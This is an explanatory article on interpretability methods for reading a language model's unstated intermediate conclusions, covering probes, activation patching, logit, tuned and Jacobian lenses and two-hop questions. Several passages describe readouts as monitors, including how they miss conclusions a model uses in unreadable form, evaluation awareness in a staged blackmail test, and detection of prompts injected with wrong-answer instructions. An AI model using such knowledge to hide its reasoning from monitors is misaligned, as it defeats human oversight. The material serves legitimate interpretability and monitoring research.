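# Reading a language model's intermediate conclusions before they shape its output

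## What an intermediate conclusion is and where in a model it can be read

An intermediate conclusion is something a language model infers from its input and may use to produce its output without stating it. A model that answers a question about a capital city may first have to work out which country the question concerns. A model that gives medical advice may estimate the user's age, and a model being tested may conclude that the situation looks staged. If the model has drawn such an inference, the numbers it computes must contain some trace of it, even if its text does not. Researchers have built several methods that try to read this trace while the computation is still running. Their interest is partly scientific and partly practical, since anyone who oversees a model would like to know what it has concluded before it acts.

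### One prompt through a transformer

Take the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". A competent model continues with "red". Getting there seems to need two steps, from the description to Mars and from Mars to its color, yet the word "Mars" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Mars is the intermediate conclusion. (A model could in principle have learned a direct association between "fourth from the Sun" and "red" and skip Mars altogether. Whether a given model does so is a question for experiment.)

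Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each word is probably one token, so the prompt has ten. The model then looks up a starting vector, or list of numbers, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in a way that many interpretability researchers have since adopted. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. GPT-3, released by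 OpenAI in 2020, has 96 layers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. For the current position, each head computes how much weight to give that position and every earlier one, mixes their vectors accordingly and adds the mixture to the current stream. It cannot look ahead. The second part, the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately, and some researchers liken it to a lookup table that responds to a pattern by adding associated information. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two updates as sums. Slightly simplified, with h for the residual stream at one position:

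m = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

new h = m + MLP(m)

The value of such a vector at one layer and one position is called an activation, and every method of reading intermediate conclusions takes activations as its input.

On the Mars prompt, the computation might run as follows, though a real model may spread the work over many more layers and positions. At first, the vector at "Sun" encodes little beyond the word itself. Attention heads bring in "fourth" and "planet" from earlier positions, and an MLP in some middle layer responds to the combination by adding a vector that stands for Mars. Meanwhile, the vector at "is" has come to encode that a color should come next, based on the word "color". Later heads copy the Mars information from "Sun" to "is", and a further layer adds learned information about the color of Mars. Finally, the model normalises the last vector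 at "is" and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the model picks its next token from them.

On this account, the Mars vector affects the answer only through what later layers do with it, so the text alone cannot reveal it. There is some evidence for this order of events. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied a two-step question with Mars as its middle item. They used a lens, a method that turns a middle-layer activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. From earlier to later layers, the top token was first "color", then "Mars", then "red".

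### Directions, probes and patching

A single entry of the vector rarely stands for a concept such as Mars. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, notes that a concept usually spreads over many activations, while a single neuron may take part in several unrelated computations. Researchers therefore look for a direction, a vector u such that the activation vector h extends far along u when the concept is present. The inner product u·h measures how strongly it is present. A classic example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "Spain" from "Madrid" and adding "France" gives a vector close to "Paris". Because the residual stream is additive, one layer can record Mars by adding a multiple of u, and any later layer can read it with an inner product. The general claim that models encode concepts linearly, called the linear representation hypothesis, is still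 unproven. Models may well hold more concepts than the vector has entries, in which case the directions cannot all be perpendicular and a reading along one of them includes small contributions from others.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one chosen variable in a model's activations. To build one for Mars, a researcher would collect prompts that imply Mars and prompts that imply other planets, run the model on all of them, and record the activation at the same layer and position each time. Fitting a linear classifier to the labelled vectors yields a direction u and a threshold, which the researcher then tests on new prompts. The probe can detect only the distinction its labels mark. It can also score well by memorising which words go with which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. To check for this, researchers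 use control tasks, in which they assign labels to words at random and train the same kind of probe on them. If that probe scores nearly as well, the original probe's score is only weak evidence that the activations represent the variable.

Activation patching tests how the output changes when part of the computation is changed. We run the model once on the Mars prompt and once on the same prompt with "eighth" in place of "fourth", which implies Neptune. We save the activation at "Sun" in some middle layer of the Neptune run, paste it into the Mars run at the same place, and let the remaining layers recompute. If "red" turns into "blue", something in that vector matters to the answer. Repeating this over layers and positions shows where the relevant information is at each stage. It doesn't show that the information is "Neptune", because a vector that only carried the word "eighth" would produce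 the same switch. A narrower version exchanges only the component along one direction. The patched vector is then h − (u·h)u + (u·h′)u, where h is the original activation, h′ is the activation from the other run, and u is a vector of length one along that direction. Ferrando and colleagues warn that crude replacements, such as zeros or noise, can push a model outside its normal range, and that later components sometimes compensate for the damage.

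### Present, readable and used

To say that a model "has concluded Mars" is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement over readouts comes from this ambiguity. The weakest meaning is that the conclusion is present in an activation, in that the vector differs systematically between inputs that imply Mars and inputs that imply something else. Taken literally, this is too easy to satisfy. The words "planet fourth from the Sun" already determine the answer for anyone who knows the solar system, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could extract Mars from a vector that encoded only the words. A better standard is that different wordings should have a common effect, so that "the fourth planet" and "the planet with Olympus Mons" shift the activation in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues used this idea to construct representations of unstated intermediate items. They averaged activations over prompts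 that implied the same item through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all items.

A conclusion is readable if a particular method recovers it from the activation more reliably than chance. Anyone who calls a conclusion readable has to name the method, because a lens that returns single tokens may miss a concept whose name takes three tokens, while a probe trained for that concept finds it easily.

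A model uses an intermediate conclusion if changing that conclusion changes the output to match. For example, replacing the conclusion "Mars" with "Neptune" should change the answer to "blue"; a garbled answer would not count. A claim of use also has to name the output, because a model can use a conclusion for one output and not for another.

The information an observer can read in a model can differ from the information the model uses, because initial training adjusts the model to predict the next token well. This training doesn't prevent a layer from leaving by-products in the residual stream that later layers ignore, and it doesn't require useful information to be in a format that suits an outside observer.

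Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where closing a bracket correctly requires knowing which opening bracket is the most recent one still open. Probes could recover the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the directions those probes had found did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a randomly chosen link. The depth directions therefore seem unnecessary in the residual stream, though further interventions suggested that the attention calculation does draw on them. These results also come only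 from very small models.

Larger models show a similar gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the output. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They found that the features most aligned with the probe and the features that most affected the model's output overlapped by only about 12%. The size of the gap seems to depend on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a concept's parent category can be decoded. Decoding and causal control both worked fairly well in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 14B, decoding often worked, but the same directions only weakly affected the model's word predictions. A favourable result on one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

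Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. Patching certain middle-layer tokens flipped the models' answers, even though probes recovered little about the count from those tokens. In the final layer, probes recovered the count with high accuracy from tokens that no longer influenced the prediction.

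A language model can rely on information that the lens used by Gurnee and colleagues does not show. When a Claude model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right column, so it must have tracked their length somehow. But the lens showed numbers only when the model was asked for the length. When the passage was in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to continue the text or name a famous author in that language. Exchanging Spanish for French along the lens directions changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish, so the model must have written it using a different record of the language from the one the lens reads.

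These two kinds of gap cause different errors when a readout is used as a warning. A conclusion that is readable but unused causes a false alarm, while one that the model uses in an unreadable form causes no warning at all. The readout then looks the same as it would if the model were safe.

### Two senses of "before"

Reading a conclusion before it shapes the output can mean earlier in depth or earlier in the text.

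Reading earlier in depth means reading at a middle layer, during the single pass that produces one token. On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last, Gurnee and colleagues found mostly noise in their readouts up to about 38. From there to about 92, the readouts carried content distinct from both the input words and the coming token, and after that they showed little except the coming token. The rest of the pass takes a fraction of a second, which is too short for a person to react, though an automatic check could hold back the token. For a one-word answer like "red", this is the only warning available. For an action that takes many tokens, such as an email or a command, stopping the model a few layers before the first token is hardly better than stopping it a few tokens later. Reading in depth is probably more useful for exposing a step that the text will never contain than for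 the time it gains.

A conclusion comes earlier in the text if it forms at a token position before the answer or action. For example, a model reading a long email thread may form a view of the sender on the first page and act on it thousands of tokens later. Models process a prompt's tokens largely in parallel, so the conclusions they form while reading it become available at almost the same time, before the first word of the reply. After that, each new token needs its own pass through the model, so an agent that writes pages of reasoning before it runs a command could give a monitor seconds or minutes. That is enough time for a second model to examine the case, and sometimes for a person to do so.

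That longer warning is not guaranteed. A later position can read from an earlier one only what was computed there at a lower layer, so if a conclusion forms near the top layer at "Sun", most of the layers at "is" cannot use it. A conclusion may also not form until something calls for it, as with the line lengths above, and that may be a question at the very end of the text.

Researchers often read at the last token of the prompt for this reason. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gives the standard justification, which is that by then attention has given the model access to every earlier token, and the next token must be computed from the activation at that position. This is strictly true only at the final layer. In the middle layers, later attention heads can still bring in information from other positions, so an observer who reads only at "is" may miss information about Mars that is still stored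 at "Sun".

### Facts, settings and plans

Mars is an example of the simplest kind of target, a fact the model needs for its answer. Such facts are good for testing readout methods because the experimenter knows in advance what the intermediate step should be and can count how often a method finds it.

It is harder to verify that a model has inferred a fact about the user or the setting. In a staged scenario that tempts a model to commit blackmail, Gurnee and colleagues found "fake" and "fictional" in the internal state of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, early in the prompt. This looks like evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The experimenters knew that the scenario was fake, but they could not independently confirm that the model had noticed. Its ordinary output often doesn't show this, because a model can answer sensibly either way.

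A plan concerns something the model has yet to do. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," a Claude model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that second line, and the later text confirmed the reading. Text can confirm a reading this way only when the model carries out its plan. If the model changes course or a monitor stops it, we can't tell from the text whether the reading was correct or a false alarm.

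## The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is the simplest vocabulary lens and needs no training. The residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so a researcher can apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding to a vector from a middle layer.

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and described the results in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. The post calls the method the logit lens, after the term for a token's score before the softmax. With h for the activation and W_U for the unembedding,

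logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the prediction the model would make at that layer if no later layer added anything. Later layers do add things, so the model never makes this prediction.

### What the logit lens picks up

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 entries and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. On a passage of ordinary prose, the lens's top token in the earliest layers was sometimes nonsense and sometimes a crude guess with the right part of speech. A reasonable guess usually appeared around the middle layers, and later layers refined it. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, the lens showed "oreceptor" before it showed the correct "oregressive".

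"Oreceptor" is an early draft of the next token. In the question about the color of the fourth planet, Mars is an intermediate conclusion, and "Mars" need not be a candidate for the next token when the model answers "red". The logit lens can show Mars only if the direction that represents the planet in a middle layer is close to the direction that would make the model write "Mars".

According to nostalgebraist, the two directions tend to be close for two reasons. The residual stream is additive, which tends to keep the vectors in the same coordinates unless there is some reason to switch. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the directions will be close. A model could rotate every vector at each layer, lose no information and compute exactly the same output, but the lens would then produce meaningless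 predictions.

In another example from the post, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma" in a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the word before then. The word may have ranked low partly because that record stayed at the position of the first "plasma" until a late attention head copied it.

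### Adding a trained correction

The logit lens worked much less well on several other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) applied it to GPT-Neo 2.7B and found nothing interpretable before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often just the input token. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. Averaged over many texts, its token probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo, whereas the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

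Their diagnosis starts with what the later layers add to h, which the logit lens sets to zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector to almost every input, zero is a poor stand-in, and a learned constant b would do better. The coordinates also drift with depth, and in some models a few entries with enormous variance appear at one layer and dominate from there on. A learned matrix A can correct for this. Together they give the tuned lens:

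tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Each layer has its own A and b. (Mathematicians call a matrix multiplication followed by a constant shift an affine map.)

To train the lens, researchers freeze the model, run it on ordinary text and adjust A and b so that the lens's distribution at each layer matches the model's final one. The quantity they minimise, averaged over the text, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

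KL(p_final ‖ p_lens) = Σ p_final(v) · log(p_final(v) / p_lens(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and large when the lens gives a low probability to a token that the model gives a high one. Training the lens requires no labelled data, because the target is the model's own output. This target also doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks, whereas a probe trained on correct answers may learn them.

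Training the tuned lens takes little compute. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, about 65 million in total, and could train the lenses for all layers of a model in under an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics cards. For a model the size of the largest GPT-2, the matrix A has about 2.6 million entries per layer. Learning a new unembedding instead would take about 80 million per layer.

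"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports results that are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from early 2023 and from models with at most 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth tested, and it removed most of the logit lens's bias. The paper also tested whether the lens relied on the same information as the model. It identified the directions in Pythia 410M whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed each one from the model itself. The directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked, with little loss, on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from LLaMA 13B.

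This is good evidence that the tuned lens follows the model's developing prediction, but none of these measures scores a lens higher for finding an unstated intermediate step.

### A three-word example

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens: "Mars" with the vector (1, 0), "red" with (0, 1), and the meaningless fragment "vah" with (−1, 0). We leave out normalisation. At some middle layer the activation is h = (2, 1), so the model has mostly computed "Mars" and has begun to shift towards "red".

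The logit lens takes the inner product of h with each token vector, which gives scores of 2, 1 and −2. Exponentiating gives 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.72 for Mars and 0.27 and 0.01 for the other two tokens.

If we add a learned bias b = (0, 2) and leave A as the identity, which changes nothing, the corrected vector is (2, 3). The scores are then 2, 3 and −2, and "red" has the highest probability, about 0.73.

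| Token | Logit lens, h = (2, 1) | With bias, h = (2, 1) | With bias, h = (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| red | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| vah | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.11 |

The activation is the same in both readouts, and it still extends twice as far along the Mars direction as along the red direction. But anyone who looked only at the top token would conclude that the model had reached the answer without an intermediate step.

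Training pushes the lens towards this result. If the model's final probabilities are 0.98 for "red" and 0.01 for each of the others, adding the bias reduces the KL divergence from about 1.23 to 0.27 (using natural logarithms). The lens that hides Mars therefore has a much lower training loss. Little of the improvement comes from the activation, since the last column shows that the lens gives "red" an even higher probability when the activation is empty.

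The example is unrealistic in one respect, because a real bias is the same for every text and would mostly raise the scores of common words like "the". A real lens has to use its matrix to favor "red" on this prompt in particular. The matrix could turn a signal such as "a color comes next" into a high score for "red", which would still push Mars out of first place.

### The two lenses on a large model

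The best comparison so far is in an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues compare the logit lens and the tuned lens with their own Jacobian lens, which transforms an activation by its layer's average linear effect on the final layer before decoding it. Layer numbers again run from 0 to 100.

On the Mars prompt, the logit lens returned fragments such as "vah", "valea" and "general" below layer 58. Above that it showed "Mars" and then "red", much as the Jacobian lens did. So the logit lens found the intermediate conclusion but missed the earlier stage, where the Jacobian lens showed "color". The pattern was similar when the model had to calculate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Both lenses found "nine" and then "seven", but only the Jacobian lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers.

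The logit lens returned mostly noise on two other prompts, a face drawn in keyboard characters and the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein. The Jacobian lens found a coherent series of concepts at the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens very useful in practice, which seems fair for the later layers.

The unevenness also appears outside Anthropic's models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) includes a prompt to think of a sport without naming it. One model wrote about the thud of a boot against a "sphere". At a middle layer, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens's top entries were punctuation fragments at around 0.001. Another model, Huginn-0125, runs the same block of layers repeatedly, and there the logit lens showed the right word at every depth, though weakly. How early the logit lens becomes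 readable probably depends a good deal on the architecture.

The tuned lens failed in a different way, by returning plausible next tokens instead of the model's intermediate conclusions. On the Mars prompt it returned "red" from layer 38 onward, twenty points of depth before the logit lens produced anything legible. On the protein it returned the next letter of the sequence, and on the face and a line of poetry it returned whitespace. "Mars" and "nine" did appear lower in its rankings at some layers. That helps a researcher who already knows which word to look for, but it is less useful for monitoring a model for conclusions that nobody anticipated.

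Gurnee and colleagues explain the "red" at layer 38 by suggesting that the lens detects what kind of token is coming and returns the most likely token of that kind. "Red" is a common color, so the guess happens to be correct on this prompt. The other possibility is that the model has already computed the answer at this early layer. Running the lens on the Neptune version of the question would help decide between the two explanations. If it returned "red" there too, the early readout would not depend on Mars.

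In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's correction depended even less on the input. Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions that the logit lens and the tuned lens assign to each token and found them nearly parallel up to about layer 33, with a cosine similarity of around 0.9, so the matrix A was changing them very little. When they removed the bias b, the two lenses gave almost identical readouts. The tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output at these depths therefore came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every input.

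In an earlier paper, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied tuned lenses to four open models and found that very common tokens dominated the early layers. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of the top readouts at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. They concluded that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them later. The bias-term result suggests a simpler explanation, that the early guesses come from the lens rather than the model. When an activation contains little information about the next token, the best a trained lens can do is return the average distribution, and it needs only a constant to do that.

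Gupta and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection. They retrained a lens while cutting the influence of the token "the" on the loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early readout. This is decent evidence that "the" doesn't dominate merely because the lens saw it often in training. It is weaker evidence against a learned constant as the cause, since even rare updates push the lens towards the token's true frequency. A more direct test would be to remove the bias from the lenses, as Gurnee and colleagues did with their own.

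### Why training on the output works against finding intermediates

A tuned lens is trained to predict the next token, but an intermediate conclusion is by definition something the model does not write. Any probability the lens gives to "Mars" when the model is about to write "red" therefore increases the lens's loss.

Token position makes this worse. In the Mars prompt, the model may work out the planet at "Sun", but the next token is "is", so a tuned lens at that position learns to return "is" even if the activation clearly represents Mars. Gurnee and colleagues saw this when they tested the lenses on prompts with known intermediate conclusions. The tuned lens did worse than both other lenses, and it recovered almost nothing in the two sets of prompts where the next token was a period or a line break.

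Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, had foreseen the problem. They wanted to know whether Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta trained mostly on English, passes through English when it works in other languages. They rejected the tuned lens because training it to match the non-English output would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. With the logit lens, they found that a model translating the French "fleur" into Chinese favoured the English word "flower" in its middle layers, and the correct Chinese word only near the end. (They don't conclude that the model translates into English first. They think the middle layers hold a concept that happens to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones.)

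There is some further evidence that the tuned lens sometimes skips to the answer because of its training objective. Gurnee and colleagues built another lens by averaging activations from passages that all lead up to the same word. This lens is also fitted to upcoming text, and it too sometimes skipped to the answer. The Jacobian lens, which was the best of the three at finding intermediate conclusions, was the worst at matching the model's next-token distribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly explains that the tuned lens is designed to show what a model is likely to predict, which can differ from what the model is computing.

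The logit lens is also biased, since it uses directions that the model learned for writing tokens. But it isn't trained to replace "Mars" with "red", so it can show the intermediate conclusion where a layer's coordinates match those of the final layer.

### Where a tuned lens has helped

The tuned lens is often the better tool for studying how a prediction develops. Gupta and colleagues used it to study how models answer multiple-choice questions. In the earlier layers, the valid options (A, B, C and D) rose to the top of the ranking, and in the later layers their order changed until one settled in first place. To check this without a lens, they took activations from a run on a different task, where the options were "positive" and "negative", and patched them into the multiple-choice run at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter when the patch was at an early layer, but answered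 "positive" or "negative" when it was at a late one. In three of the four models, this switch came at about the depth the tuned lens had indicated. In the fourth, Llama 3 8B, the lens placed it too late, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, stayed near the top of the ranking.

A readout of this kind could also help detect prompts that have been tampered with. Belrose and colleagues took prompts from nine tasks, added an instruction to print a wrong answer, and recorded how the probability of each possible answer changed from layer to layer in Pythia 12B. A detector trained only on normal prompts separated the altered ones perfectly or almost perfectly on five tasks, and usually did better with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. But a simpler detector, which used no lens and measured how unusual the middle-layer activation was, did equally well on those five tasks, better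 than the tuned lens on two others, and worse on one. The tuned lens therefore adds little, at least for detecting these old and rather crude attacks.

Elsewhere, the tuned lens has had mixed results. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". The logit lens never ranked the right token first in layers 0 to 15, and its best accuracy at any layer was 28%, while a small neural network trained to correct the activations reached 100%. Tuned lenses made the answers readable two to five layers earlier than the logit lens but were still less accurate than the network. Some of the network's advantage may come from learning the capitals itself instead of reading them from the activations. Still, the logit lens's best accuracy on a concept strongly predicted whether adding that concept's direction to the residual stream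 would change the output, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. On image inputs, *LatentLens* (2026) found that a tuned lens improved on the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points for one pairing of language and vision models and did worse for the other three.

CODI is a method that trains a model to reason in hidden vectors instead of written words. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, gave a CODI model a word problem in which a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each current member recruits 2 more. The logit lens showed the two intermediate values, 8 and 16, in the third and fifth hidden vectors, but not the final answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that the logit lens recovered all the intermediate steps in short problems, but mostly just the last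 one in problems with seven or nine steps.

In 2026, a further experiment applied a tuned lens to the same word problem. A lens trained on ordinary math text showed "10" in several of the hidden vectors, where the logit lens did not. The experimenter took this to be the final answer, but the correct answer is 24. The "10" might be a wrong answer that the model was heading towards (8 plus 2, perhaps), or it might be an artefact of the lens. Even if the model was heading towards 10, only the logit lens showed the intermediate steps. A second tuned lens, trained on the hidden vectors themselves, did worse than the first and seemed largely to copy the final layer.

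## Unstated middle steps in two-hop questions

Experimenters often test readout methods on two-hop questions, which chain two facts, because they know the intermediate conclusion in advance. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. The middle item, Lennon, is called the bridge entity. In the question about the color of the fourth planet, the bridge entity is Mars.

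The bridge entity appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a lens that returns "John" is not just copying a word from the input or showing an early version of the answer. Two-hop questions are also easy to produce, because a program can join thousands of facts from a public database such as Wikidata. And by asking about each hop separately, experimenters can distinguish a model that lacks one of the facts from a model that has both but fails to combine them.

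### Scoring recall of the bridge entity

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They wrote 45,595 questions in 52 categories and used them to test Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One question is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

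Their internal entity recall score, ENTREC, is the logit lens applied to a single token:

ENTREC = log softmax(W_U norm(h)) at the first token of the bridge entity's name

Here h is the activation in some layer at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". A log probability is hard to interpret on its own, so Yang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts. They replaced the song with "Thriller", or changed the relation to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", and checked whether the log probability for Stevie Wonder was higher in the original prompt. By chance, it would be higher half the time. At the best layer, it was higher in 71% of cases in the 7B model and 78% in the 70B model when the song changed, and in 63% and 76% when the relation changed.

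The 71% is weak evidence of a usable first hop because that peak falls in the last layer. At that depth, ENTREC is the log probability that the model would write "Stevie" as the next word, and writers often put a name after such a description. Nothing in the last layer at this position can influence later positions, so this reading can't be a step towards naming the mother. The 63% figure comes from layer 20 of 32 and is better evidence, though it is closer to chance.

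For the second hop, Yang and colleagues asked whether recalling Stevie Wonder more strongly would make the model answer more as it does when the prompt names him. They compared the two-hop prompt with the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". With p₂ and p₁ for the model's output distributions on the two prompts, the consistency score is

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one distribution gives a low probability to tokens that the other favours. The score doesn't depend on the true answer. If a model that uses the bridge entity names the wrong mother for Stevie Wonder when asked about him directly, it should name the same wrong mother on the two-hop prompt.

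Let g be the direction in which a small change to h raises ENTREC fastest. Yang and colleagues replaced h with h + αg and used the derivative at α = 0 to check whether the consistency score starts to rise as α increases. At the best layer, it rose for 64% of prompts in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B model and 61% in the 70B model, compared with 50% in a model with random weights. Larger models therefore did better on the first hop but not on the second. Yang and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that, as models grow, they improve faster at recalling single facts than at combining them.

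This test records only the sign of the effect of a tiny change, so a prompt counts as a success even if the effect is negligible. The combined result is also weaker than it first appears, because the two hops succeeded together about as often as they would if their successes were independent. In the 7B model, both hops succeeded on up to 46% of prompts, where chance would give 25%. But their separate peak success rates were 71% and 64%, which would give about 45% if the successes were independent. (This comparison is approximate because the two peaks come from neighbouring layers.) We would expect more overlap if the model went through the bridge entity on some prompts and not on others.

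The evidence is stronger in some categories. In the 70B model, both hops succeeded on more than 64% of prompts in 12 of the 52 categories, where 64% is the rate expected if each hop succeeds 80% of the time. One category, which asks for the national anthem of a country described indirectly, passed this threshold in all three models. Yang and colleagues looked for only one route through the network, so models may combine facts in ways this test misses.

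### Correct answers without a bridge

Because "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" occur together in many texts, a model may have learned to link them directly, without representing John Lennon. Researchers call this a shortcut. Shortcuts are a problem for evaluating readouts, because a lens that correctly finds no trace of Lennon will be scored as a miss.

One way to reduce the problem is to test the model on questions with part of the wording deleted. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, started from 82,020 two-hop questions and asked each model two incomplete versions of each, such as "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model still answered "Yoko Ono", they discarded the question. This left about 70,000 to 74,000 questions per model. The filter removes cases where the model guesses a famous name or relies on a strong link between song and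 spouse, but it can't rule out an association that only the full wording triggers.

SOCRATES, a dataset from late 2024, filters its questions more strictly. One question of the type it tests asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, so the bridge entity is 1984. The dataset excludes questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training text, and questions that a model could guess from common answers or from part of the wording. This left 7,232 pairs of single-hop and multi-hop queries. Tests of 41 models on these pairs measured how often a model that knew both facts could combine them without writing the middle step.

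The results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models succeeded on over 80% of questions when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. An average over all types would hide this difference. A readout method that works well on countries has worked on the cases where models are most likely to form the middle step.

Researchers can avoid shortcuts more completely by inventing the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on synthetic facts, which no earlier text could have connected. The models failed to combine two synthetic facts but could succeed in combining a synthetic fact with a real one. For example, a model might learn an invented person's favourite programming language and then correctly name the language's designer. Such a success is strong evidence of silent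 two-step reasoning. The failures are harder to interpret because models may store facts differently during a short fine-tuning run than during the much longer initial training.

### When the second hop comes too late

Biran and colleagues also asked where in the network each hop happens. They used Patchscopes instead of a vocabulary lens. Patchscopes uses the model itself to describe one of its activations in words. They took an activation from the two-hop prompt and substituted it for the final "x" in a second prompt, which listed names with short descriptions ("Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation"). The model then continued the list. If any of three continuations named John Lennon, they counted the activation as encoding John Lennon. Unlike the logit lens, this method can return names that span several tokens.

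They applied the method at two positions, the last token of the first item ("Imagine") and the last token of the prompt ("is"). For questions the model answered correctly, the table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at "is" | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
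| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity became readable at "Imagine" well before the answer became readable at "is". Patchscopes found the bridge entity at "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of these questions, depending on the model, and the answer at "is" in 71% to 86%. In between, information has to move from "Imagine" to "is". When Biran and colleagues blocked attention between the two positions in seven layers at a time, the model often changed its answer. This check or at least one of two others detected a transfer in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

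This order suggests one reason models sometimes store both facts and still fail to answer the question. A transformer runs through its layers once per token. If the representation of John Lennon reaches the last position at layer 20, only the layers above 20 can look up his spouse, and they can't use a fact that the model stores only in lower layers.

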